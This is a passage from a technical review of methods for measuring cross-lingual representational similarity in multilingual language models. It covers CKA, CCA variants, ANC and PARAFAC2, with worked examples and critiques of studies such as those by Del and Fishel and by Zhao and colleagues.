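Besides computing similarity scores, Muller and colleagues replaced the weights of two neighbouring layers with random numbers, fine-tuned the whole model on a task in one language, and tested it in that language and in others. The table gives the results for parsing after fine-tuning on English. The score is the percentage of words that the model links to the right word with the right grammatical label.

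| Layers given random weights | English | Average of other languages |
|---|---|---|
| None (score) | 88.98 | 53.23 |
| 1–2 (change) | −0.96 | −15.77 |
| 3–4 | −0.66 | −6.51 |
| 5–6 | −0.93 | −3.39 |
| 7–8 | −0.55 | −1.47 |
| 9–10 | +0.04 | +0.29 |
| 11–12 | −0.09 | +1.00 |

Almost all the damage to other languages came from randomising layers in the lower half of the model. The researchers also tested on different kinds of English to check whether scores would fall in the same way on any unfamiliar text. Randomising the two lowest layers lowered the score by 0.91 points on English literature and by 5.82 points on a French translation of the original English test set.

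The experiment shows that the lowest layers contain something the model needs to process other languages, but it does not show that this is alignment. Fine-tuning on English retrains the random layers to process English, but not Russian or Hindi. A model that kept its languages entirely separate in the lower layers would therefore also lose more performance in the other languages than in English.

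An earlier study by Conneau, Wu and colleagues (2019), *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, helps to separate these explanations. They trained small models on English and one other language. When they gave each language its own version of layers 1 to 3, parsing scores in the other language fell by only 2.8 points on average. When they separated layers 1 to 6, scores fell by 17.8 points. The two studies used different models and languages, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, transfer does not seem to require the languages to share their lower layers, as long as each language's layers have learned to produce activations that the upper layers can use.

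Muller and colleagues also linked similarity to transfer. Randomising the lower layers reduced both transfer and CKA between languages. Across 17 languages, average similarity to the source language correlated with the size of the transfer gap at about 0.75 for parsing and part-of-speech tagging and 0.47 for recognising names. Languages with little training text probably score low on both similarity and transfer, so the correlation does not establish that similarity causes transfer.

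Conneau and colleagues had also used CKA and mean pooling, on models with eight layers. Two models trained separately, one on each language, were only slightly less similar than the two languages inside a bilingual model, and both scored above an encoder with random weights. In both cases, similarity was highest in the first few layers and lower in the last ones. Later papers cite this work in support of the rising curve, but the curve it reports mostly falls. The shape of the curve therefore depends on the model as well as on the index and the pooling method.

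### Crossing the two choices

In 2021, Del and Fishel tested each index with each pooling method. They ran 10,000 translated XNLI examples for each language pair through mBERT, comparing English with Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, Polish and French. The table shows the trend they found from the lower to the middle layers.

| Index | CLS pooling | Mean pooling |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | Falls | Rises slightly |
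| SVCCA with 20 directions | Rises | Rises |
| CKA | Rises | Rises |

Only PWCCA with CLS pooling, the combination Singh and colleagues had used, produced the decline. Changing either choice was enough to reverse it.

They then checked whether CLS activations contain information about the sentence. In layers 0 to 4, their average cosine similarity was close to 1 for both translations and random pairs, and searching with CLS activations almost never found the right translation. Even the activation of the first ordinary token worked better in these layers. CLS activations improved in later layers, but mean pooling was still about 30 percentage points more accurate.

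The high PWCCA in layers where the activations are almost useless may come from whitening, which magnifies small differences between sentences. At the input, the CLS token has the same activation for every sentence, so centring leaves nothing to correlate. In the next few layers, the activations differ slightly, and these differences may reflect length or punctuation, which a sentence often shares with its translation. Del and Fishel did not test this explanation. They point out that two copies of a matrix of random numbers would score 1 on every index, so a high score alone cannot show that activations are meaningful.

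The evidence against CLS pooling in the lower layers is strong, because the search for translations does not depend on any of the three indexes. The case against PWCCA is weaker. With mean pooling, it changed in the same direction as the other indexes, and in the English–Finnish models of the previous section it rose through the early middle layers. Del and Fishel recommended SVCCA or CKA partly because their curves matched earlier findings about mBERT. That is a sensible reason to prefer an index, but the match cannot then count as independent evidence for the curve.

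They then compared 378 language pairs with CKA and mean pooling. Most languages were similar in the middle layers, and in XLM-R similarity peaked at layer 7. Urdu and Hindi differed from the rest, as did Swahili and Thai to some extent. An average over many languages can therefore hide a few that the model handles differently.

Pooling still makes a large difference in causal models. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared models that had each learned a single language. They computed CKA on the FLORES sentences for 36 language pairs, with both matched and shuffled translations.

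| Pooling | Matched | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Average giving more weight to later tokens | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| One row per matched word | 0.38 | 0.03 |

The same models could thus appear either 38% or 78% similar. The matched score was well above the shuffled one in all three cases, so the conclusion that translations resemble each other does not depend on the choice. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that mean pooling gave similar results to max pooling, which keeps each neuron's highest value, but that using only the last token could be unstable in causal models.

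### What CKA and ANC measure

Linear CKA, the version in all these studies, can be written with the covariance matrices from the section on CCA:

CKA = ‖C_XY‖² / (‖C_X‖ × ‖C_Y‖)

Here ‖C‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of C. In the example from that section, C_X is diag(4, 1), C_Y is diag(1, 1) and C_XY is diag(1.6, 0.3). The numerator is 2.56 + 0.09 = 2.65 and the denominator is √17 × √2 ≈ 5.83, so CKA is about 0.45.

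We get the same number by comparing sentences. For a centred matrix X, XXᵀ is an n-by-n table of the dot products between every pair of sentences. YYᵀ is the corresponding table for the other language. If we write out each table as one long list, CKA is the cosine similarity between the two lists. It is high when sentences that resemble each other in one language have translations that also resemble each other.

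Like CCA, CKA uses the squared correlations between the principal directions of X and those of Y, but it weights each one by the variance of the two directions. In the example, the first direction contributes 2.56 of the 2.65 in the numerator, or 97%, because it has much higher variance in X than the second.

Average neuron-wise correlation (ANC), which Del and Fishel introduced in 2022, is simpler:

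ANC = (1/p) Σ |corr(xⱼ, yⱼ)|

where xⱼ and yⱼ are the values of neuron j in the two languages. In the example, the two correlations are 0.8 and 0.3, so ANC is 0.55. This equals the mean canonical correlation only because each neuron in X already corresponds to the same neuron in Y.

We can see how the three indexes differ by comparing two orthonormal neurons (uncorrelated, each with length 1) with an altered copy of them.

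| Change to the copy | Mean CCA | CKA | ANC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch one neuron tenfold | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Rotate both neurons by 45 degrees | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Swap the two neurons | 1 | 1 | 0 |

After the stretch, the covariance matrices are proportional to diag(1, 1) and diag(100, 1), and the cross-covariance matrix to diag(10, 1). CKA is therefore 101/(√2 × √10,001) = 0.71. ANC stays at 1 because correlation does not depend on scale. After the rotation, each new neuron is an equal mix of the two originals, so its correlation with the neuron it replaced is 1/√2 = 0.71. CKA stays at 1 because rotation does not affect dot products between sentences. The imaginary languages A and C from the first section differ by this stretch, and A and B differ by the swap.

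Zhou and colleagues found that real models show the same effect as the rotation. The models were trained separately, so the neurons of one did not correspond to those of another. CKA was 0.71, but a search for translations was right only 0.2% of the time. When the researchers fitted a rotation on parallel sentences and applied it to one model's activations, CKA did not change, but the search was right 88.7% of the time. A more flexible linear map raised CKA to 0.76 but lowered the search's accuracy to 81.4%, so a higher CKA does not guarantee that translations are easier to find.

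### A model that CKA rates as dissimilar

Del and Fishel base their case against CKA on a model they trained themselves. They trained three versions of XLM-R on English, French, Estonian and Bulgarian text. The versions differed only in where each layer normalises its activations to control their scale. One version used Normformer, a design that adds normalisation steps.

All three transferred about equally well. After fine-tuning on English XNLI, the Normformer version scored 79% in English, 72% in French and 71% in Bulgarian. But its CKA between languages, measured with mean pooling, rose through layers 0 to 5 and then dropped to about zero in layers 6 to 12. A second training run from different random weights gave the same result. In layers 6 to 12, PWCCA and SVCCA were between 0.5 and 0.8, and more than half of the English sentences were still closest to their French translations.

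Del and Fishel suspected the way CKA weights directions by variance but did not identify the cause. A single neuron with high variance would be enough to make CKA low. Suppose a layer has 768 uncorrelated neurons, and 767 of them have a variance of 1 and match perfectly between languages. The last has a variance of 100 in both languages, but its values for a sentence and for the translation are unrelated. CKA is then 767/(100² + 767) = 0.07, while ANC and mean CCA are both above 0.99. Searching for translations by cosine similarity would still mostly work, because the other 767 neurons together contribute more to the length of each vector.

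The case is less damaging to CKA because CKA did detect the similarity that the XNLI classifier relied on most directly. The classifier takes the CLS activation at the last layer as its input, and after fine-tuning, CKA found that activation similar across languages. But CKA remained close to zero for the mean-pooled activations in layers 6 to 11, so it missed whatever similarity allowed sentences to match their translations in those layers.

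ANC was high throughout the Normformer version, with the familiar rise and later fall. Del and Fishel then applied it to nine existing models: four sizes of XLM-R, from 270 million to 10.7 billion parameters, and five sizes of XGLM, a family of causal models with up to 7.5 billion. In all nine, similarity between English and four other languages rose and then fell. Only the results for the causal models and the larger XLM-R models are new evidence of this pattern, because Del and Fishel had already required ANC to reproduce it in mBERT and the smallest XLM-R before they would trust the measure.

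### Are neurons aligned one to one?

ANC assumes that a neuron has the same role in every language. This is a reasonable starting point within one network, because every language passes through the same weights. Most language models also add each layer's output to its input, which makes a neuron more likely to keep its role from layer to layer. The scores support the assumption too, since ANC reached about 0.7 in the middle layers of mBERT and XLM-R, which would be very unlikely if roles were assigned separately in each language. Because the score is a plain average, a researcher can list the neurons that raise or lower it, which CCA and CKA do not allow.

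A low score is harder to interpret, because it could mean that two languages share little content or that the content they share is rotated, as in the second row of the stretch-and-rotation table.

Even when the score is high, a classifier trained on one language may fail on another, because correlation ignores scale. Suppose a classifier trained on language A adds neuron 1 to three times neuron 2 and outputs positive when the sum is above zero. In A, it outputs positive for both questions and negative for both statements. In C, neuron 1 is ten times as large. ANC between A and C is 1, but the same classifier outputs positive for both weather sentences and negative for both sport sentences, so it now separates sentences by topic instead of form.

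The absolute value in the formula raises a similar problem. Del and Fishel justify it by saying that the next layer can undo a sign change with a negative weight. But their argument for ANC is that a classifier keeps its English weights when it processes French. If a neuron rises in English whenever it falls in French, those weights will push the French answer in the wrong direction, yet the neuron still gets a perfect ANC score. *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines ANC without the absolute value, which avoids the problem but makes scores from the two versions incomparable.

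### Matching an index to a claim

Each index fits one of the claims about similarity from the first section.

| Index | What a perfect score establishes | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | Linear readout | Any offset, stretching or mixing of neurons that a linear map can undo |
| CKA | Matching distances, up to one overall scale | Offsets and rotations |
| ANC | Matching neurons, up to sign and scale | Offsets, and changes in the sign or scale of any neuron |

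None of them tests matching use, the claim that later layers use the content in the same way. Re-initialising layers comes closer because it measures performance, but the fine-tuning that follows makes the result hard to interpret.

Some of these claims can hold in a model when others don't. In the Leiden University bachelor's thesis *Probing cross-lingual differences in how LLMs represent Natural Language Inference*, Ramos Fernandez (2026) studied Olmo 3 7B Instruct, a model trained almost entirely on English. The model did very badly when asked in Japanese whether one sentence followed from another. Yet a linear classifier trained on its activations for Japanese sentences recovered the answer well in the middle and later layers, so linear readout held for this task. Classifiers trained on one language worked best on another in the middle layers, but Japanese was a consistent outlier, so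 shared coordinates held less well there.

ANC is the closest fit of the three for questions about zero-shot transfer, because a transferred classifier depends on individual neurons. CKA suits questions about whether a model organises sentences the same way in both languages. CCA suits comparisons between separately trained models, whose neurons have no common order.

### Indexes on current models

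Holmström and colleagues used their 21 causal models to test how well such indexes predict transfer between languages. They computed CKA and ANC from 1,012 parallel sentences in ten languages, averaging over layers and language pairs. They also fine-tuned each model in English on five tasks and averaged its accuracy in the other languages.

The table includes a newer index, interlingual local overlap (ILO), which is based on the five nearest neighbours of each token's activation. It measures how often these neighbours include tokens from other languages, and how many of the other languages appear among each language's neighbours.

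| Model | CKA | ANC | ILO | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Qwen3-8B had the best transfer score of these six models and the second-lowest CKA. Across all 21 models, CKA stayed between 0.58 and 0.73 and was unrelated to transfer. This may be partly because CKA is biased upwards when there are few sentences relative to the number of neurons, as a later section explains. ANC was more closely related to transfer, but mainly because it separated one family of models from another. Only ILO was still related to transfer after controls for model size, family and task. Its overall rank correlation with transfer was 0.90.

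ILO, the best predictor of transfer in this study, measures whether languages mix. It does not use translation pairs, so it does not check whether a sentence lies near its own translation. OPT has an ANC of 0.35 despite learning from mostly English text, so a score of this size may depend a good deal on names, numbers and sentence length.

Huang and colleagues compared languages within each model and got a more favourable result for ANC. Its average correlation with performance was 0.95 on m-MMLU, a multilingual knowledge test, and 0.90 on Belebele, a reading comprehension test. An index that ranks languages well within one model can still rank models poorly.

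*High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models* also finds that ANC in Aya Expanse, a multilingual causal model, was high for pairs of languages with plenty of training text and lower for pairs that included a low-resource language. Languages from the same family or region also scored higher with one another than with other groups. How ANC rose and fell through the layers varied from pair to pair, so the pattern Del and Fishel found for English and four European languages may not hold as clearly elsewhere.

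Some recent studies count how many nearest neighbours a sentence shares across two languages, a local version of the distance-matching test that Doshi and colleagues used. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* reports that the overlap between English and four other languages peaks in the middle layers of LLaMA3-8B and Aya Expanse 8B. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, gave English book passages to one model and their German translations to another. The neighbours overlapped only weakly, though again most in the middle layers. Because the models differed as well as the languages, some of the mismatch may be due to the models.

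Cosine similarity remains common because it needs only one pair of sentences. Unlike the other indexes, it usually works on activations that researchers have not centred. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, show why this is risky. They treat each token's activation as one vector common to all tokens plus random variation. Averaging preserves the common vector while the variation partly cancels out, so longer sentences end up closer together whatever they mean. For two unrelated sentences with m and k tokens, the expected cosine similarity is roughly

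1 / √((1 + c/m)(1 + c/k))

where c is the size of the random variation relative to the common vector, both squared. With c at 41, the value in their simulation, two sentences of 10 tokens have an expected similarity of 0.20, and two of 40 tokens have 0.49.

In Mistral-7B, the ratio of the two sentence lengths explained 23% of the variance in cosine similarity between English and French and 33% between English and German, but less than 1% of the variance in CKA. This comparison favours CKA too strongly because Mitra and Kumar computed CKA only on tokens with the same spelling in both languages. There could be as few as three of these per sentence pair, and the average CKA was 0.9997. A score from so few tokens is weak evidence about whole sentences. They also describe linear CKA as unaffected by any invertible linear transformation, which the tenfold stretch above disproves.

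A simple correction is to compare translations with unrelated sentences. *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval* (2025) divides the average cosine similarity between English inputs and their counterparts in another language by the average between different inputs in that other language. If the averages are 0.99 and 0.95, the ratio is 1.04, so translations score only slightly higher than different inputs. But the numerator compares two languages and the denominator only one, so a constant offset between the languages lowers the ratio even when every sentence otherwise matches its translation. Using unrelated pairs from the same two languages in the denominator would avoid this.

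## PARAFAC2: factorising many languages at once

The indexes in the previous sections compare two languages at a time. With 33 languages there are 528 pairs, which gives 6,864 scores for a model with an embedding layer and 12 further layers. CCA also finds new directions for every pair, so English could score 0.8 with both French and Hindi but share different content with each. PARAFAC2, short for parallel factor analysis 2, factorises the matrices of all the languages together. It finds one common set of directions and measures how strongly each language uses each of them. *A Joint Matrix Factorization Analysis of Multilingual Representations* (Zhao, Ziser and colleagues, 2023) applied it to 33 languages.

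### One set of directions for every language

Suppose each language l has a matrix C_l, and the columns stand for the same things in every matrix. For Zhao and colleagues, they are the neurons of one multilingual model. PARAFAC2 approximates each matrix as

C_l ≈ U_l S_l Vᵀ

V is the same for all languages, and each of its k columns is a direction in the space of neurons. Each language l has its own U_l and its own diagonal matrix S_l. The k numbers on the diagonal of S_l are the language's signature.

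The formula resembles SVD, but the columns of U_l and V need not be perpendicular. The first signature value refers to the same direction in every language, unlike the singular values that Dubossarsky and colleagues compared.

Take two more imaginary languages, E and F, with C_E = diag(3, 1) and C_F = diag(3, 0.2). If U_l and V are identity matrices, the signatures are (3, 1) and (3, 0.2). Their means are 2 and 1.6, and their cosine similarity is

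(3 × 3 + 1 × 0.2) / (√10 × √9.04) ≈ 0.97

The mean measures a signature's overall strength, and the cosine measures how similarly two languages divide their strength among the directions. A language with the signature (6, 2) has twice E's mean but a cosine similarity of 1 with E. A language with the signature (1, 3) has the same mean as E but a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it.

### Why the model needs a constraint

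The formula alone does not determine the signatures. Multiplying the first column of U_E by 3 and dividing the first signature value by 3 leaves the product unchanged, so the signature (1, 1) would fit language E as well as (3, 1). The formula does not determine the directions in V either, because U_l can compensate for any invertible mixing of them. Roald, Schenker and colleagues (2021) point out in *An AO-ADMM approach to constraining PARAFAC2 on all modes* that the unconstrained model is equivalent to an ordinary factorisation of all the matrices stacked together, which generally has no unique solution.

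Harshman (1972) dealt with this in *PARAFAC2* by requiring U_lᵀU_l to be the same for every language. The diagonal entries of this product are the squared lengths of the columns of U_l, and the other entries depend on the angles between them. The columns can rotate or reflect as a group from one language to the next, but their lengths and the angles between them stay the same, so any difference in strength has to appear in the signature.

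Harshman wanted to analyse data from several groups of people who had taken the same tests. If two underlying factors, such as memory and vocabulary, correlate for some basic reason, it may be reasonable to assume that they correlate equally in every group and that only the size of their influence varies. This assumption is harder to justify for languages, since two grammatical features may correlate in Finnish but not in Hindi. Harshman suggested also fitting a model in which the correlations can vary between groups. If that model fits much better, the assumption is probably wrong.

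Even with the constraint, two languages are too few to determine the signatures. The matrices for E and F also have an exact solution with the signatures (5.3, 4.0) and (3.8, 1.1). In this solution, the columns of V point along (15, −1) and (−3, 1), and the two columns of U_l have a cosine similarity of 0.83 in both languages. The signatures have means of 4.7 and 2.5 instead of 2 and 1.6, and their cosine similarity is 0.93. The example of E and F therefore shows only how to calculate with signatures.

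More languages rule out such alternatives. *Some uniqueness results for PARAFAC2* (ten Berge and Kiers, 1996) proved that with two directions, four matrices are almost always enough to rule them out, and three are enough if the signature values cannot be negative. For larger k, the theory is less complete. Zhao and colleagues credit Harshman with showing that the solution is unique, but he had no formal proof and relied on tests with synthetic data.

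*PARAFAC2* (Kiers, ten Berge and Bro, 1999) cites a later proof that requires at least k(k + 1)(k + 2)(k + 3)/24 matrices for k directions. That is 15 matrices for three directions and 35 for four, so 33 languages would meet the condition only up to k = 3. However, the condition is stricter than necessary. In simulations with random data, Kiers and colleagues recovered the original signatures in all 40 data sets with four matrices, but in only 15 of the 40 with three. They conjecture that four matrices are enough in practice for any k.

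Even then, the order of the directions is arbitrary, and so is the overall scale of each one, which researchers fix by giving the columns a standard length. A signature value can also change sign in a single language if the matching column of U_l changes sign too. When the columns of U_l are perpendicular, each value can change sign separately, so language E could have the signature (3, −1), with a mean of 1 instead of 2. Harshman addressed this by requiring signature values to be non-negative. Zhao and colleagues do not mention such a requirement, although their main results depend on the mean.

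### Fitting the model and choosing k

Kiers and colleagues fit the model by alternating least squares, which improves one part of the solution while holding the rest fixed. They write U_l as P_l H, where the columns of P_l are perpendicular and have length 1, and H is a k-by-k matrix that all the languages share. U_lᵀU_l then equals HᵀH in every language, so the constraint holds automatically. The procedure has four steps:

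1. Stack the matrices of all the languages and take their top k principal directions as the first version of V. Set H and every S_l to the identity matrix.
2. Hold V, H and S_l fixed and find the best P_l for each language. An SVD of H S_l Vᵀ C_lᵀ gives the answer: the singular values are discarded and the two sets of singular vectors multiplied together.
3. Hold every P_l fixed, replace each C_l with the smaller matrix P_lᵀC_l, and update H, V and the signatures in turn by least squares.
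4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the total squared error hardly changes.

No step can increase the error, so the procedure settles, but not always on the best solution. In a simulation by Kiers and colleagues with 24 noisy matrices and three directions, 95% of runs fell short of the best fit found, though a fit only 0.01% below the best counted as falling short. The best of 20 runs still recovered the signatures in every noisy data set. Kiers and colleagues recommend using several random starts as well as the start in step 1, especially when there are many matrices.

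The researcher also has to choose k. PARAFAC2 can never fit better than PCA of the stacked matrices with the same number of directions, so Kiers and colleagues compare the two fits to see how much the PARAFAC2 constraint reduces the variance explained. Harshman notes that the solution stops being unique when k exceeds the number of factors in the data.

The choice of k can change the conclusion about two languages. Keeping one direction for E and F explains 95% of the total sum of squares (18 of 19.04). Both signatures are then 3, so the languages look identical. Also keeping the second direction lowers both means and shows the difference. Zhao and colleagues do not report their k, so it is hard to judge how much of each mean comes from weak directions.

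Weak directions are also the hardest to estimate. Roald and colleagues show that the effect of noise on a column of U_l is inversely proportional to that column's signature value. If E and F had equal noise, the error in the second column would be five times as large for F, whose signature value is 0.2, as for E, whose value is 1.

### An earlier use in finding translations

Researchers used PARAFAC2 to compare languages before they applied it to neural networks. *Cross-language information retrieval using PARAFAC2* (Chew, Bader and colleagues, 2007) used it to search for documents on the same topic in different languages. The standard method at the time, latent semantic analysis (LSA), merged all the translations of a passage into one document, counted the words in each document and applied SVD to the table of weighted counts. The resulting vectors tended to group documents by language instead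 of topic.

Chew and colleagues blamed differences in how languages divide information into words. Their Arabic Bible had 440,435 words and their English one 789,744, so English had more influence on the merged documents. They instead made a separate table for each of five languages, with a row for each word and a column for each of 31,226 Bible verses. V had one row per verse and was the same for every language, because they reasoned that a verse expresses the same concepts in each translation. U_l connected the words of language l to those concepts.

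They tested the method on the 114 chapters of the Quran in the same five languages, using 240 directions. When a search covered one target language at a time, the correct translation came first in 83% of searches between different languages, compared with 70% for LSA. (The published averages, 0.866 and 0.760, also include searches in which a chapter only had to find itself.)

A harder test mixed all 570 chapters and measured what share of the top five results were versions of the query chapter. This share rose from 26% with LSA to 40% with PARAFAC2. The query chapter is always among the results, so the lowest possible share is 20%, and 40% means that the top five contained about one translation on average. Chew and colleagues doubted that this was enough to stop documents from clustering by language. They returned to PARAFAC2 in *An information-theoretic, vector-space-model approach to cross-language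 information retrieval* (2011), which also covers other ways of weighting and factorising word counts.

### One multilingual model and 33 monolingual ones

Zhao and colleagues share a different part of the factorisation. Their V describes the neurons of a multilingual model, and they do not use translations. They compare the multilingual model with a control model for each language, trained only on that language.

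Zhao and colleagues trained all the models from scratch to predict hidden words. The multilingual model has the XLM-R design and learned from Wikipedia text in 33 languages. The 33 monolingual models have the closely related RoBERTa design. Every model has 12 layers of 768 neurons and uses the same tokenizer. To give each language the same amount of text, they cut every Wikipedia down to the size of the Hindi one, about 30 million tokens.

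They then took sentences from treebanks, which are collections of text in which linguists have labelled the grammar of every word. For each language, they ran the sentences through the multilingual model and the matching monolingual model and recorded the activations for every word. This gave two matrices with one row per word, Y_l from the multilingual model and Z_l from the monolingual one. Both models read the same sentences with the same tokenizer, so the rows match exactly, without the problems of loose translation or differing word order.

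The matrix for each language is the cross-covariance

C_l = Z_lᵀY_l

which has 768 rows and 768 columns however many words the treebank contains. PARAFAC2 factorises the 33 matrices together. In each approximation, V picks out directions in the multilingual model, S_l scales them and U_l connects them to the monolingual model. A high signature value means that a direction in the multilingual model covaries strongly with one in the monolingual model.

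As printed, the formula does not divide by the number of words, so doubling the size of a treebank would roughly double the signature. Zhao and colleagues found no correlation between signatures and treebank size over all words, so they probably adjusted for size in the calculation.

The researchers repeated the analysis for 17 morphosyntactic categories (grammatical properties such as case, gender, number and tense). For each category, they kept only the words labelled for it and left out any language with fewer than 100 such words. Probing, a more common approach, trains a classifier to predict the label from the activations, so its results depend partly on the classifier's design. PARAFAC2 avoids this dependence.

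### Signatures across layers and languages

The mean signature fell from the lower to the upper layers. The decline was significant in 28 of the 33 languages on a test for steady trends, after correction for the number of tests. The exceptions were Arabic, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean and Swedish. Most grammatical categories showed the same decline, but comparison (as in "big, bigger") and polarity (whether a form is negative) stayed fairly constant. Each applies to fewer than 1% of the words, which may be too few for the models to process them differently from layer to layer.

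The spread of the means across languages narrowed up to layer 6 and then widened. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the middle layers align languages in a shared subspace and that the upper layers specialise in the training task. They cite Singh and colleagues, whose similarity scores fell with depth, and Muller and colleagues, whose scores rose and then fell.

Both comparisons are indirect. Singh and colleagues compared two languages within one network, while a signature reflects how two networks process one language. Separately trained networks may grow less alike with depth, regardless of how similarity between languages changes. The spread is also a weak sign of alignment, because languages with the signatures (3, 1) and (1, 3) have equal means but use the directions differently. The falling means could also explain part of the narrowing, since halving every signature divides the variance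 by four. They cannot explain why the spread widened again after layer 6 while the means continued to fall.

Chinese and Japanese had clearly lower means than the other languages. Both use characters that stand for words or parts of words, so Zhao and colleagues converted the Chinese text to Pinyin without tone marks and the Japanese text to Romaji, both of which use the Latin alphabet. They then retrained the models, and the means for the two languages moved closer to the rest everywhere except the embedding layer.

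The writing system therefore makes a difference, but the test does not show which aspect matters. Romanisation reduces the number of distinct characters, changes how the tokenizer splits words, and creates subwords that Chinese and Japanese share with languages in Latin script. Pinyin without tones also gives many words the same spelling. Romanising a language with a non-Latin phonetic script, such as Hindi or Greek, would have helped to separate these effects.

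To check that the results were not peculiar to small models, Zhao and colleagues replaced their multilingual model with the public version of XLM-R, which was trained on far more text, and kept the same monolingual models. The trends in the middle layers and the correlations between the mean signature and properties of each language were similar. With the public model, the correlation was −0.65 for the number of distinct characters, −0.28 for the variety of vocabulary and −0.02 for treebank size. Chinese and Japanese have far more characters than the other languages and low signatures, which may account for much of the −0.65 correlation.

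The public model's signatures were very low in the embedding and final layers. Zhao and colleagues say they expected this because they had trained the monolingual models themselves. But they had also trained their own multilingual model separately from the monolingual ones, so separate training cannot fully explain the low signatures. Differences in training text or activation scale could also be responsible.

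### Related languages and low-resource training

Zhao and colleagues also compared related languages with a diverse group of ten that included Arabic, Chinese, Finnish and Hindi. At layers 0, 6 and 12, the variance of the mean signatures in the diverse group differed significantly from that among Germanic, Romance and Slavic languages. This also held for words labelled for number, person or tense, but not for gender. Zhao and colleagues suggest that gender is an exception because the treebanks use only four values for it, which limits how much languages can differ.

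The low-resource experiment comes closer to testing what causes a high signature. For each of English, French, Korean, Turkish and Vietnamese, Zhao and colleagues cut the language's training text to 10% and retrained both the multilingual model and that language's monolingual model.

The signatures for English and French hardly changed. The signatures for Korean, Turkish and Vietnamese, which had no close relatives among the 33 languages, fell from about 0.3 to nearly zero, particularly after the embedding layer. Poor monolingual models cannot easily explain the contrast, because the English and French monolingual models were also trained on only 10% of their text. The Latin alphabet cannot explain it either, because Turkish and Vietnamese also use that alphabet.

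This is the study's best evidence that related languages support one another in a multilingual model. But it comes from only five languages, and English and French may have another advantage, because text in other languages often includes English and French names and phrases.

Zhao and colleagues also showed the multilingual model the scarce language more often, by sampling each language in proportion to the size of its text raised to the power 0.3. With 32 languages at full size and one at 10%, this raises the scarce language's share of training from 0.3% to 1.5%. The signatures improved only slightly, so repeating a small amount of text does not seem to make up for the lack of related languages.

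### The family tree

To build a family tree, Zhao and colleagues computed the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the signatures of every pair of languages, then repeatedly joined the closest groups. The distance between E and F would be 0.03. With all words included, the tree at layer 6 largely separated Germanic, Romance and Slavic languages, placed Romanian with the other Romance languages, and mostly kept the West, South and East Slavic branches together.

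They built another tree by averaging the distances over the 16 categories other than part of speech, and judged that it matched the accepted language families better. Arabic and Hebrew now shared a branch, and Chinese and Japanese were separate from the other families.

The position of Japanese in this tree is an artefact. When a language had no data for a category, Zhao and colleagues set its distance to every other language at 1. The Japanese and Korean data had labels only for part of speech, which the tree left out, so all their distances were 1 regardless of their signatures. Chinese lacked nine of the 16 categories. Missing labels could also make related languages look closer if their treebanks tend to cover the same categories. The tree built from all words is better evidence because it does not have this problem.

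### Predicting benchmark scores

Zhao and colleagues then checked whether the mean signature predicts how well published models perform in each language on XTREME, a collection of nine multilingual tasks. The table gives the correlations with XLM-R's performance. The last column gives the correlation needed for significance at the 5% level, given the number of languages.

| Task | Languages | Layer 6 | Layer 12 | Needed for significance |
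|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding translations (BUCC) | 4 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Answering questions (TyDiQA) | 6 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Recognising paraphrases (PAWS-X) | 7 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Answering questions (MLQA) | 7 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Answering questions (XQuAD) | 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI) | 12 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Finding translations (Tatoeba) | 21 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
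| Recognising names | 22 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Labelling parts of speech | 22 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The highest correlation at layer 12, 0.83, is among the least informative because it comes from only four languages. The results for names and parts of speech are more convincing because they cover 22 languages each. The correlation was weak on Tatoeba, which had nearly as many languages and directly tests whether translations lie close together.

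Zhao and colleagues' detailed results for XLM-R do not support their claim that the last layers gave the highest correlations for most tasks. Layer 6 had a higher correlation than layer 12 on six of the nine tasks and the same correlation on XQuAD. They also tested 13 layers and four published models, so some high correlations would be likely by chance.

The signatures correlated more strongly with part-of-speech labelling scores for XLM-R than for the other three models, whose correlations at layer 12 were between 0.36 and 0.40. This suggests that the signatures reflect XLM-R's design or tokenizer as well as the languages. Every language had the same amount of training text, so differences in amount cannot have produced the signatures. But a script that the tokenizer handles badly could lower both the signature and the benchmark score, so the correlations do not show that closeness to a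 monolingual model improves performance.

### What a signature can miss

Two languages can have identical signatures while the multilingual model treats them differently. Return to languages A and B from the first section, where the first neuron encodes topic in A and form in B. Suppose that in both monolingual models, the first neuron encodes topic and the second encodes form. Over the four sentences, the cross-covariance matrices are

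C_A = diag(4, 4)

C_B = a matrix with 0 and 4 in its first row and 4 and 0 in its second

PARAFAC2 can fit both languages exactly with V equal to the identity matrix and the signature (4, 4). U_A is the identity matrix and U_B swaps the two neurons, which the constraint allows because a swap changes neither lengths nor angles. The means are equal and the cosine similarity is 1. The languages then differ only in U_l, which the signature does not include.

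Signatures also depend on the scale of the activations. The topic neuron's values are ten times as large in language C as in A. With the same monolingual model, C_C is diag(40, 4), so the mean signature rises from 4 to 22 even though the multilingual model encodes the same content. Zhao and colleagues compare their mean with an SVCCA score, which does not change when all the activations are doubled. Giving the directions in V and U_l a standard length does not remove the scale of the activations.

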